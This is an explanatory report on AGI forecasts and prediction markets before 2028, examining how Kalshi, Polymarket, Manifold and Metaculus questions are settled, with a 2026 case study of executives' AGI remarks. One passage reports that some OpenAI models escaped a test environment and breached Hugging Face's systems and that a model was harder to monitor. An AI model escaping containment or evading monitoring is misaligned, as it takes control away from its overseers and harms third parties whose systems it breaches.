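# Forecasts and prediction markets on AGI before 2028, and how their questions are settled

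## What a question about AGI by a date consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work. There is no more exact definition that everyone accepts, but several websites publish running estimates of when AGI will arrive. Some let people trade contracts, and others score the forecasts people submit. A common question is whether AGI will arrive before 2028.

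Three estimates from 2026 show how widely the answers can differ. In April, traders on Kalshi, an American exchange, put a 26% chance on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2028, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare offers Kalshi's contract to its users. In May, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, a play-money market, stood at 15%. In late October, the midpoint of the combined forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system, which makes arrival before 2028 slightly more likely than not.

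Some of the spread may come from timing, since a lot happened in AI between April and October, and the three sites have different users. But the figures would probably differ even if they came from the same day, because the sites ask different questions. Kalshi's contract pays out if OpenAI says it has AGI. Metaculus's forecasters estimate when one system will pass a fixed list of tests. Manifold's traders guess whether someone will eventually judge that a system can do any intellectual task a person can. All three figures can be good estimates at once. OpenAI might announce AGI based on a system that fails one of Metaculus's tests, or a system might pass every test without convincing Manifold's moderators that it can do any intellectual task a person can.

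Resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as Yes, by when, and on what evidence. A percentage is not much use without them. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained that prediction markets and Metaculus "are constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The complaint is hard on the people who write the criteria, many of whom are trying to turn a vague word into something checkable.

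### Contracts, prices and forecasts

A prediction market is an exchange where users buy and sell contracts tied to the outcome of real-life events, and prices move as traders weigh the odds (The Korea Times, *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*, 2026). In this report, a contract pays $1 if the answer to its question turns out to be Yes and nothing if it is No. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Manifold works in much the same way but uses a currency that can't be spent elsewhere.

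Early in 2026, Octagon AI, a site that tracks Kalshi's markets, listed the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2028 at 28 cents for Yes and 73 cents for No. Someone who buys 100 Yes contracts pays $28. If OpenAI makes the announcement in time, she collects $100, a profit of $72. Otherwise, she loses her $28. Ignoring fees, the bet breaks even on average if the chance of an announcement is 28%, so people read a price of 28 cents as a 28% chance, called the implied probability.

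The No price implies a slightly different probability from the Yes price, and a news story that reports a single percentage leaves out the difference. A buyer of 100 No contracts pays $73 and collects $100 if the deadline passes without an announcement, so he breaks even when the chance of an announcement is 27%. On the same list, the contract for an announcement before 2030 cost 48 cents for Yes and 57 cents for No, so the break-even chances were 48% and 43%.

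A forecasting platform collects probability estimates without trading, so it has no market price. On Metaculus, the main example, users submit their estimates without staking money. The site combines these into one forecast and scores each user once the outcome is clear. By Metaculus's October count, about 1,800 people had forecast on the "weakly general" question.

### Target, deadline, evidence and resolver

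Every question of this sort has four parts. The target is the event that would make the answer Yes. The deadline is the last moment at which that event can still count. The evidence is the material on which a decision may rest, such as a company's own statement, press reports or published test results. The resolver is the person, company, panel or vote that makes the decision. For the three questions above they look like this:

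| | Kalshi, before 2028 | Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Manifold, before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | One AI system passes every test on a list | Someone creates a system able to do any intellectual task a person can |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | None: forecasters supply a date | End of 2027 |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own word | Publicly announced test results | A public announcement, plus judgement |
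| Resolver | Kalshi | Metaculus | Manifold's moderators |

Casual readers notice the target and the deadline but usually skip the other two parts, which can matter just as much. Polymarket has a question on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by the end of 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that compares the fine print of such markets, says Polymarket's question relies on a consensus of reporting from multiple sources, with no tie-break if they conflict. Kalshi has a narrower rule, which Solflare gives as "Outcome verified from OpenAI." If newspapers reported an OpenAI executive's ambiguous remark as an announcement, the remark could plausibly count on Polymarket but not on Kalshi.

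Platforms also differ in how they settle the question. On Polymarket, approved users propose an outcome, and an outside system run by the UMA project, the "optimistic oracle", arbitrates. It is called optimistic because a proposed outcome stands unless somebody disputes it. On Manifold, a moderator added a note to the AGI question in November 2025 that ties it to another market, on the year in which AGI arrives. If that market resolves No for 2027 and every earlier year, the AGI question also resolves No. If it resolves Yes, according to the note, "we dig into the nitty gritty", so traders are partly betting on how that review will turn out.

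### A yes/no question and a date question

On Kalshi and Manifold, people bet Yes or No on whether AGI will arrive by a deadline. Metaculus's best-known AGI questions have no deadline, so forecasters assign probabilities to possible dates instead. The site combines their forecasts and reports three dates, labelled the lower 25%, the median and the upper 75% in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The combined forecast gives a 25% chance of arrival by the first date, 50% by the second and 75% by the third.

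A date forecast therefore implies an answer to every deadline question, though the reader may have to calculate it. On 26 October 2026 the three dates for "weakly general" AI were 23 September 2026, 3 September 2027 and 1 November 2029. The start of 2028 falls about four months into the 26-month period between the median and the latest date. If the probability in that period is spread evenly, the chance of arrival before 2028 is about 54%.

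The earliest of those dates had already passed when the forecast stood at these values, and the question was still open, so more than a quarter of the forecast's weight was on dates in the past. Some forecasters may believe that a system has already met the tests and that the ruling will follow, while others may not have updated their forecasts. A reader who is sure that no system had met the tests by late October would have to discard that weight, and a rough calculation from the remainder gives only about a 36% chance before 2028. The headline median does not show how much the estimate can depend on that weight.

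Yes/no questions with different deadlines can also be combined into a rough date forecast. In April, the prices on Solflare for an announcement by OpenAI were 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Subtracting each price from the next gives an 11% chance that the announcement comes during 2027 and an 18% chance that it comes in 2028 or 2029. The remaining 56% covers later dates and the possibility that OpenAI never makes one.

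Date questions have to record the answer "never" somehow, which is awkward. In July 2025, forecasters on the "weakly general" question put 1.5% of their probability beyond 2200, where the scale ends. Very late answers also raise an average far more than a median. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies a harder Metaculus question, displays an "expected" year of 2036, while Metaculus's median for that question was November 2030. Part of the difference may be real disagreement, as only 23 people had traded on the copy, but an expected year and a median would differ even if everyone agreed.

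### What people mean by AGI

The target is where most of the trouble lies, because people use the term AGI in at least three ways.

OpenAI's Charter, its statement of founding principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard points out, this requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing each step. The wording is open to interpretation, since "most" could refer to the number of occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and a lot of economically valuable work is physical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but only requires a system to match human performance at most such work, and emphasises measurable performance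 rather than autonomy.

A stricter meaning is human-level performance on all cognitive tasks, as in Manifold's description, "any intellectual task that a human being can". Changing "most" to "any" makes a large difference, because one persistent weakness would disqualify a system that does nearly everything else well. Surveys of AI researchers have used an even stricter target, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer in a 2023 survey was 2047 for that target and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. They add that changes in framing can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

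Other people consider learning essential to AGI. A person can pick up an unfamiliar job or game from a little experience, and on this view an AI system that cannot do the same is not general, however much it knows. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI that can learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, according to The Information. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this ability by putting a system into a game-like environment without instructions and checking whether it can work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, Business Standard reported. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said this was not proof of AGI because real life is less closed and rule-bound than the games.

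People can agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. For example, a system might keep accounts, draft contracts, write software and, through robots, drive lorries and run warehouses. It might work for months without supervision and outperform people in jobs that account for 60% of all wages. But it might be unable to follow the plot of a silent film, and it might play a new card game badly until engineers retrained it on thousands of recorded hands, while a twelve-year-old could learn the game in an afternoon. This system would be AGI under the Charter's wording if "most" means most wages. It would not be AGI under a definition that requires every cognitive task, because it can't follow the film, or under one based on how well a system learns, because it needs so much retraining to play the card game.

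### Announcement, checklist and judged questions

Question writers have dealt with this ambiguity in three ways.

An announcement question resolves according to whether a company or government says that AGI has arrived. The question's writer leaves the definition of AGI to the announcer. A public statement is usually easier to check than a capability, but it can still be ambiguous. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a remark about Astra that stopped short of a formal claim. The price of a contract on an OpenAI announcement also reflects the company's incentives, its lawyers' advice and its willingness to use the term. If a rival company built the imagined system above, the OpenAI contracts would pay nothing. In mid-2026 Polymarket's traders gave OpenAI a 12% chance of announcing AGI before 2027, according to ClearMarket's figures, while Manifold's *Will we get AGI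 before 2027?* put the chance of AGI itself at 3%. Real money and play money attract different people, so the rules may not explain the whole gap, but it is consistent with traders thinking that OpenAI might announce AGI before anyone has built it.

A checklist question replaces the word AGI with a list of tests that one system has to pass. Metaculus's harder version, for "general AI", includes a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine. A checklist lets people argue about results instead of definitions, but the forecast depends heavily on which tests are chosen. In October, the lower-quartile date for the harder list on Metaculus was 26 March 2028, which put the chance of a Yes before 2028 at a little under 25%. That was less than half the chance for the site's "weakly general" list. Passing a list also may not satisfy people with a broader idea of AGI. Manifold's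 *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its author will decline to call the system that passes the harder list AGI. It stood at 76% in April 2026, but it had only seven traders, too few to be reliable.

A judged question is settled by somebody's opinion of whether a system is AGI. The judge may be the question's author, a moderator, a panel or a crowd. The judge can consider evidence that no list anticipated, but traders have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. Some questions that look like checklists are also judged. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* has numbered conditions, including expert-level performance in at least five domains and the ability to learn entirely new tasks with minimal instruction, but it names no tests or pass marks, so someone still has to decide whether a system meets the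 conditions. For Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*, the question's author repeats a poll each January until more than half of the respondents say that AGI existed in the previous year. The author explains that people have proposed many criteria for AGI and "we don't know which one people will actually converge on".

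## Questions settled by a company's announcement

Several contracts pay out if OpenAI announces that it has AGI. On 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but that readers could decide for themselves. Whether a remark like this counts as an announcement depends on the wording of each contract's rules.

### The rules of the contracts

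Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* resolves to Yes if, by 31 December 2026, Eastern Time, "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces that it has created" AGI, and to No otherwise. The main evidence is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used".

The rules don't define AGI, which is normal for an announcement question. They also don't define "official representative" or "announces", and a dispute would probably be about those terms. A press release headed "We have built AGI" would clearly count as an announcement, but an executive's reply to a reporter might not. ClearMarket gives the wording a C for clarity, partly because whoever settles the question has discretion over what triggers a Yes.

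The sentence about credible reporting has two possible meanings. It might allow news reports only as evidence of what OpenAI said, which would help if the company made its statement at a private event. Or it might allow them as evidence that the statement counted as an announcement of AGI, so the answer would be Yes if enough newspapers wrote that it did. The choice between these meanings doesn't matter when a company issues a press release, but it could decide the outcome when somebody makes an ambiguous remark.

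Kalshi's contract on OpenAI doesn't mention representatives or reporters. In the version on Solflare with the latest deadline, the market resolves to Yes "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and the only source is OpenAI. The contract's titles are less precise. Solflare's users see "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", which sounds like a question about technology. *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), from the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, lists the contract as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Someone who had read only that name might expect a looser standard than the one in the rules, because an executive can claim something in passing, while an announcement is more deliberate.

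It is also uncertain which of OpenAI's statements Kalshi would accept. In the month the regulator listed the AGI product, Kalshi (2024) also filed a contract on the release of a model called GPT-4.5, with "press releases and communications from OpenAI" as its basis. If Kalshi reads the AGI contract in the same way, a president speaking at a company briefing could be a source.

Kalshi also has a contract on whether any company "officially announces" AGI. Statements by more people can settle this one as Yes, but traders who bet on No can cite the word "officially" to argue that a casual remark doesn't count.

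Earlier versions of the OpenAI contracts offer only a little guidance. Kalshi's contracts for 2024 and 2025 both resolved No, according to Octagon AI. Polymarket's contract for 2025 had the same wording as the current one and drew about 1,000 traders. Its Yes shares sold for a tenth of a cent in the last trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks the exchange.

The background notes to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) mention two suggestive remarks by people at OpenAI. In 2024, an employee claimed that the company had already achieved AGI, in the sense of being "better than most humans at most tasks". In January 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". But an ordinary employee may not count as an official representative, and Altman said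 only that the company knew how to build AGI, not that it had done so. Neither case shows how an exchange would settle a question if a company's president said it had achieved AGI.

### What people said in September 2026

Days before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. But at the launch briefing on 3 September, Brockman said that if we look back in a couple of years and ask when someone created AGI, the answer will be "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

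Brockman went further, saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, citing the Washington Post). He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was a change from his position earlier in the year, when he had put OpenAI's progress at 80 percent, according to the title of *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*.

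OpenAI did not repeat the claim in writing. Its launch materials described a model that was better at operating computers, writing software and working through unfamiliar problems, and Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in them. On 8 September the company published *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026). The post calls Astra "a major step forward in AI capability" and "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but a company could say the same about a model that was well short of AGI.

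On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without hedging on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Sherwood News reported that he then said the company might be a simple app that billions of people used briefly before it went out of business. In late August, less than two weeks before he again declared that AGI had arrived, he told investors that it was a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares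 AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

### Whether the remarks count

The best argument for Yes on Polymarket is that Brockman met every condition in the rules. He is the president of OpenAI and was speaking at the company's briefing about its own product, so it would be hard to deny that he was an official representative. "We're there" can only mean that OpenAI has reached AGI. The rules don't require a press release or particular wording, and they make no exception for opinions. Some news organisations attributed the claim to the company as well as to Brockman. In Axios' headline, OpenAI welcomes readers to the AGI era, and Live Science's headline begins "OpenAI claims".

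The argument for No is that Brockman gave an opinion and OpenAI announced nothing. He said "I think" each time and said that Astra "might" be the model. He also left the decision to his audience, which is unusual for an announcement. If the head of a drug company said he thought a new pill cured migraine but patients could decide for themselves, the company wouldn't have announced a cure, even if headlines reported one. The main source under Polymarket's rules is official information from OpenAI, and the launch materials are the obvious place to look for it.

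OpenAI also had a more formal process, in which the board determines when the company has attained AGI, according to the company's published description of its structure quoted in the Manifold market *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*. If that arrangement still applied, OpenAI would naturally have announced a determination by the board, but Brockman didn't mention one in his reported remarks.

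No is probably the better reading, although a Yes ruling would not be absurd. Even on the more generous interpretation, the clause about credible reporting is not enough to justify Yes, because reporters agreed on roughly what Brockman said but not on what it meant. Axios, despite its headline, wrote that Astra could eventually be seen as the arrival of AGI and that Brockman was giving his personal belief. Constantin wrote that Brockman had told reporters the model qualified.

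The case for Yes is weaker on Kalshi, because it accepts only OpenAI as a source, so newspaper headlines don't count. A trader would have to persuade Kalshi that the briefing was a communication from OpenAI and that "I think we're there" was the announcement. If Kalshi accepted this, it would have to settle its contracts for 2027, 2028 and 2030 all as Yes, since the remark came before all three deadlines. Anyone who buys the contract for an announcement before 2028 is therefore betting partly on how Kalshi treats ambiguous remarks, including future ones.

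Altman's comment doesn't settle anything by itself, because he could consider the term irrelevant even if OpenAI had a system that met somebody's definition. The comment does weaken the case that OpenAI as a company was announcing AGI that week, since its chief executive had just dismissed the idea.

Unlike Brockman's remark, Huang's post is clear: it says "AGI has arrived". But Huang doesn't represent OpenAI, so his post can't settle a contract on what OpenAI announces. It has a better chance under Kalshi's any-company contract, because Huang runs Nvidia. A trader would still have to show that a post on X is official, and that a company can announce AGI that another company built.

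### Prices and settlement after the launch

Betting on an announcement by OpenAI seems to have continued after both statements. On 7 September, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reported the views of "crypto bettors" on what OpenAI would announce before 2027, which would make little sense if Polymarket had already settled its contract.

It is unclear how far prices on Polymarket and Kalshi moved after the briefing, whether either exchange has since settled its contract, or whether anyone has disputed an outcome. An open contract would not mean that the exchange had ruled against Brockman's remark, because these contracts can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve No only after it has passed. Anyone using a price from the autumn should first check the contract's current status on the exchange.

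American exchanges were closed for a holiday on the Monday after Huang's post, and on Tuesday 8 September Nvidia's shares fell 2%, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. SoftBank, also heavily exposed to OpenAI, gained 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, attributed the gains to OpenAI having the best model for the first time in about a year. If he is right, investors were reacting to a good product and could have done the same if nobody had used the word AGI.

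Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide because they reflect too many other factors. He prefers real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. If people expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, real rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. The heads of AI companies have talked about growth of 5% or 10% or more, which would imply real rates near 10%.

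Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin thinks spending on data centres explains some of that, but Astra added little to the rise. He also cited work by two MIT economists, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-dated Treasury bonds dropped by over 0.1 points on average when a major model came out and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin takes this to suggest that the releases have tended to disappoint investors.

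Interest rates are not a direct test of whether Astra is AGI, since a system could meet some definitions of AGI and still take years to affect growth while companies reorganise their work around it. But if investors had believed Brockman and Huang, as well as the AI companies' claims about growth, rates should have moved much more than they did.

### Why a company might declare AGI, or avoid it

The price of an announcement contract estimates how likely a company is to say it has AGI. Companies have reasons for making or avoiding this claim that have little to do with how capable their systems are.

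Some of the reasons are contractual. In the description of OpenAI's structure quoted in *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, AGI falls outside Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology. Declaring AGI could therefore have been worth a great deal to OpenAI and costly to Microsoft, and lawyers on both sides would have cared about the exact words. The arrangement between the two companies also came to include an expert panel. Miller (2026), in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, reported in April that the AGI agreement had ended. If so, Brockman could speak more freely in September than a year or two earlier, when a stray remark might have had legal consequences.

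Traders have disagreed about how much such contracts matter. On the Manifold market *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one commenter cited reports that OpenAI needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, and concluded that a claim was probably years away. Another replied that "they just have to claim it" for the market to resolve Yes, and thought the company was already hinting at it. The second commenter was right about how the market resolves, since OpenAI could claim AGI without meeting a contract's conditions, but the reported profit requirement was a good reason for OpenAI not to do so.

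Publicity and sales, however, give companies a reason to declare AGI. When Huang declared it, the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive to do so. He plainly did, because Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and in the same post Huang promised that another 400,000 were on the way. But Nvidia can also sell chips without declaring AGI. TechSpot pointed out that Huang had also stressed the need for more computing power on the August call, where he dismissed AGI as a goal.

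OpenAI also had reasons not to formally announce AGI. Astra was its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Axios, the company also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in some tests. In July OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A formal statement that OpenAI had built AGI and was now selling it would have drawn more attention to these problems and seemed inconsistent with the chief scientist's call for slowdowns.

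Brockman's hedged remark got OpenAI many of the headlines that a formal announcement would have brought, but committed the company to much less. There is no evidence that he planned this. But any company in OpenAI's position has an incentive to prefer ambiguous statements, and announcement contracts work worst when statements are ambiguous.

The company that makes the most prominent claim to AGI may also not have the most capable system. Astra scored 61 on an index of general reasoning from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor and behind models from Anthropic and Meta, according to Live Science. It did far better on ARC-AGI-3, and the president of ARC Prize called it the best model his organisation had ever tested. Someone who thinks the reasoning index is the better measure might conclude that if Astra is AGI, Anthropic's and Meta's models are too, but that would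 not affect the OpenAI contracts.

### The case for asking about announcements

The advantage of an announcement question is that it can be settled without deciding what intelligence is. This matters because researchers who examined Astra couldn't agree on a standard. One of them, quoted by the Australian Computer Society, did not believe on the public evidence that Astra was AGI, but her reason was that there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" against which to judge it. If she is right, it may never be settled whether Astra is AGI, even though in most years it is clear whether OpenAI has announced AGI.

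Checking a statement is also easy. To decide whether OpenAI made an announcement in 2025, somebody only had to follow the news. A serious test of a system's abilities requires access to the system, people to run the tests and a decision about what score is good enough. Since whoever makes the announcement can use any definition, Kalshi doesn't have to work out which one Brockman had in mind. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", which differs from the wording in the company's Charter.

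A declaration can also matter in itself. If a government announces that a domestic company has built AGI, other governments may respond whether or not researchers agree. The RAND Forecasting Initiative states explicitly in its question that the technical community's view does not affect the answer. Forecasters should consider the political incentives to make a declaration as well as technical progress.

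A question settled by a company's announcement works well when the company either says nothing about having AGI or says plainly that it has it. The question is harder to settle when someone important says something close to that, though better wording can make such a statement less likely to matter.

### Looser and tighter wordings

Some question writers accept looser statements. The Manifold market for 2025 would have resolved Yes if OpenAI "or a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman" claimed to have achieved AGI. A claim is a less strict requirement than an announcement, and because the writer names Brockman, traders couldn't dispute whether he can speak for the company. If the same question had run in 2026, his remark would probably have been enough for a Yes.

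The Manifold market on hints has even looser criteria. It covers official actions or statements that amount to a weak claim to AGI, along with steps that OpenAI had reserved for when it achieved AGI. The market's author admits that nobody can define a hint in advance, and promises to judge that part personally and not to trade in the market. "Welcome to the AGI era", said by the president at an official launch, would be about as clear a hint as the author could expect.

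The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a national government would declare by 31 July 2026 that it, or an organisation based in or affiliated with its country, had achieved AGI. The declaration had to be public, come from an official source, such as a minister or agency, speaking in an official capacity, and use the term "AGI" or "Artificial General Intelligence". It also had to claim clearly that someone had achieved AGI, and be presented "as a formal announcement or major claim of achievement".

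In the writers' examples, a statement by an American official that "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would count, but a French official saying the same of the United States would not, because France would not be claiming credit. Casual or speculative remarks such as "this could be AGI" and "this is practically AGI" would not count, nor would an announcement of "superintelligence" that left out the required term.

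Brockman's words would probably not meet the same standard if it applied to companies. He was speaking in an official capacity and used the term, but "I think it might be about this model" is very close to "this could be AGI", which the standard excludes. "I think we're there" is closer to a real claim, but it is hard to call it a formal announcement because he left his audience to decide. The table compares the wordings, assuming each remark came before the deadline.

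| Wording | Whose statement counts | What it has to be | Brockman's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, hint or claim | OpenAI | A hint at AGI or a claim to have it | Almost certainly Yes |
| Manifold, claim | OpenAI or a top executive | A claim to have achieved AGI | Probably Yes |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or an official representative | An announcement that OpenAI has created AGI | Arguable, probably No |
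| Kalshi, OpenAI only | OpenAI | An announcement that OpenAI has attained AGI | Probably No |
| RAND's standard, applied to companies | An official source in an official capacity | A clear and formal claim that uses the term | Almost certainly No |

RAND's wording still leaves some room for argument. A minister might write "AGI has arrived, congratulations to OpenAI" on a social media account that she uses for both official and personal posts. Someone would have to decide whether she was speaking officially and whether a congratulatory post was a "major claim of achievement". RAND's list of examples would narrow that argument a lot, but Polymarket's three sentences contain nothing similar.

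Another way to tighten a question is to limit it to one product. Metaculus had a question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI, and it resolved No. The launch and its accompanying documents are the obvious place to look for a claim about a named model. A question about Astra alone would have been easier to settle than one about OpenAI in general, particularly if the rules had limited the evidence to written launch materials. It would also have expired quickly, and it would not have covered a declaration about any other model.

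Tighter rules also make the forecast depend more on what a company formally claims and less on what it builds. Under RAND's standard, a company could avoid a Yes indefinitely by having its executives say "I think", even if it had built a system that did most people's jobs and sold it to every large employer in the world. A forecaster who expected such a system to be built and sold that widely before 2028 could still reasonably put the chance of a qualifying announcement at 5%.

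## Questions settled by a list of tests

Someone who expects very capable AI but no formal announcement may prefer a question settled by a list of tests. The two best-known questions of this kind are on Metaculus, and both were still open in late October 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI's president said he thought the company had reached AGI.

### The two lists on Metaculus

The easier question opened in January 2020 and asks for the date of the first "weakly general" AI system. An early version of its text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the same target simply an artificial general intelligence. A typical college-educated person is supposed to find all four tests easy:

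- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working only from images of the pages of a paper from about 2015 to 2020
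- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

One unified system has to do all of this. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game. This rules out a chatbot combined with a separate Atari player.

The harder question asks about the first "general" AI system. Its criteria, which Manifold reproduces in full for its own copy of the question, are:

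- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, when equipped with suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled
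- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only one attempt at each

The standard is that at least some humans can complete each test. Very few could pass all four, since MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine and abstract algebra. The list requires broader exam knowledge than most people have, but only a hobbyist's skill at building a model kit.

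Either question can resolve without anyone running the tests in public if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can satisfy the criteria. A small panel votes if people disagree. Both questions therefore depend partly on what developers announce. OpenAI could probably settle the easier one by stating that Astra meets all four criteria, if Metaculus found the statement credible. No developer seems to have made such a statement.

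### Where the easier list stands

According to Blockchain News, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that leading models had already met every benchmark on the easier list except the Atari game. It is hard to find anyone who has run the tests as written, though he may well be right about what the models can do.

Mollick counts the Turing test as passed, but nobody can win the Loebner Silver Prize any more because the organisers discontinued the contest after 2019, when they held it without judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 blog post, reconstructs the traditional final. In each of four rounds, four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning one bot and one human by instant message. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver.

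According to the post, even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If the judges can't tell the bot from a person, each has a 50% chance of guessing wrong. The chance that at least two of four guess wrong is 11 in 16, or about 69%, so a perfect bot would fail nearly a third of the time. Metaculus doesn't specify how many contests a system would have to win to pass "reliably".

A bot can also give itself away by being too capable. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, gave the example of asking for the population of Norway. An exact answer would be suspicious, because most people have no idea. Today's assistants would give the exact answer, so a developer would have to train or instruct one to act ignorant. The post's author, writing in the era of GPT-4, thought that this could be fixed fairly easily but that chatbots were otherwise far from winning silver.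 The second judgement is now out of date. But an expert judge can still spend the whole session probing one weakness, which makes the contest much harder than a casual chat. There seems to be no record of a full contest of this kind with a 2026 model.

The Winograd test measures whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The parcel wouldn't go through the letterbox because it was too thick", "it" means the parcel, but if "thick" becomes "narrow", "it" means the letterbox. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande, the data set Metaculus suggests. That was just below the threshold, and models have improved a lot since, so a current one would almost certainly pass. But developers have largely stopped publishing Winogrande scores, because every good model now gets a nearly perfect score and the test no longer helps people choose between them.

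Ability is even less in doubt for the SAT. The 75th percentile in 2016 was 600 out of 800, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that by August 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, had conceded his bet against AI writing a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. But the criterion's early wording also required that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet probably fails this requirement, and outsiders can't check. At least some later copies of the criterion omit this condition.

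### The Atari game

Computers have been able to play Montezuma's Revenge well for years. Superinteressante's *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos* describes Agent57, a DeepMind system that outscored a typical human at all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including this one. But it could play only one game well at a time, so it wasn't the unified system Metaculus requires. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* explains that systems of this type also learn by trial and error over many simulated games, sometimes millions, while Metaculus allows less than 100 hours of play.

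Language models, by contrast, could talk about a game but not play it. The Popular Science article, from April 2026, quotes a paper by Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues as saying that a language model would almost certainly fail at an unfamiliar game. Five months later, Astra did much better than that at several games.

One was Portal, a puzzle game in a 3D world, which Astra completed in about 24 hours for an enthusiast called CozyBlaze. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, he says the game stayed paused while the model was processing. The pauses may not matter under Metaculus's rule, since even the full 24 hours is well below the 100-hour limit. But Astra also received data on the player's position, and Metaculus allows only information shown on the screen.

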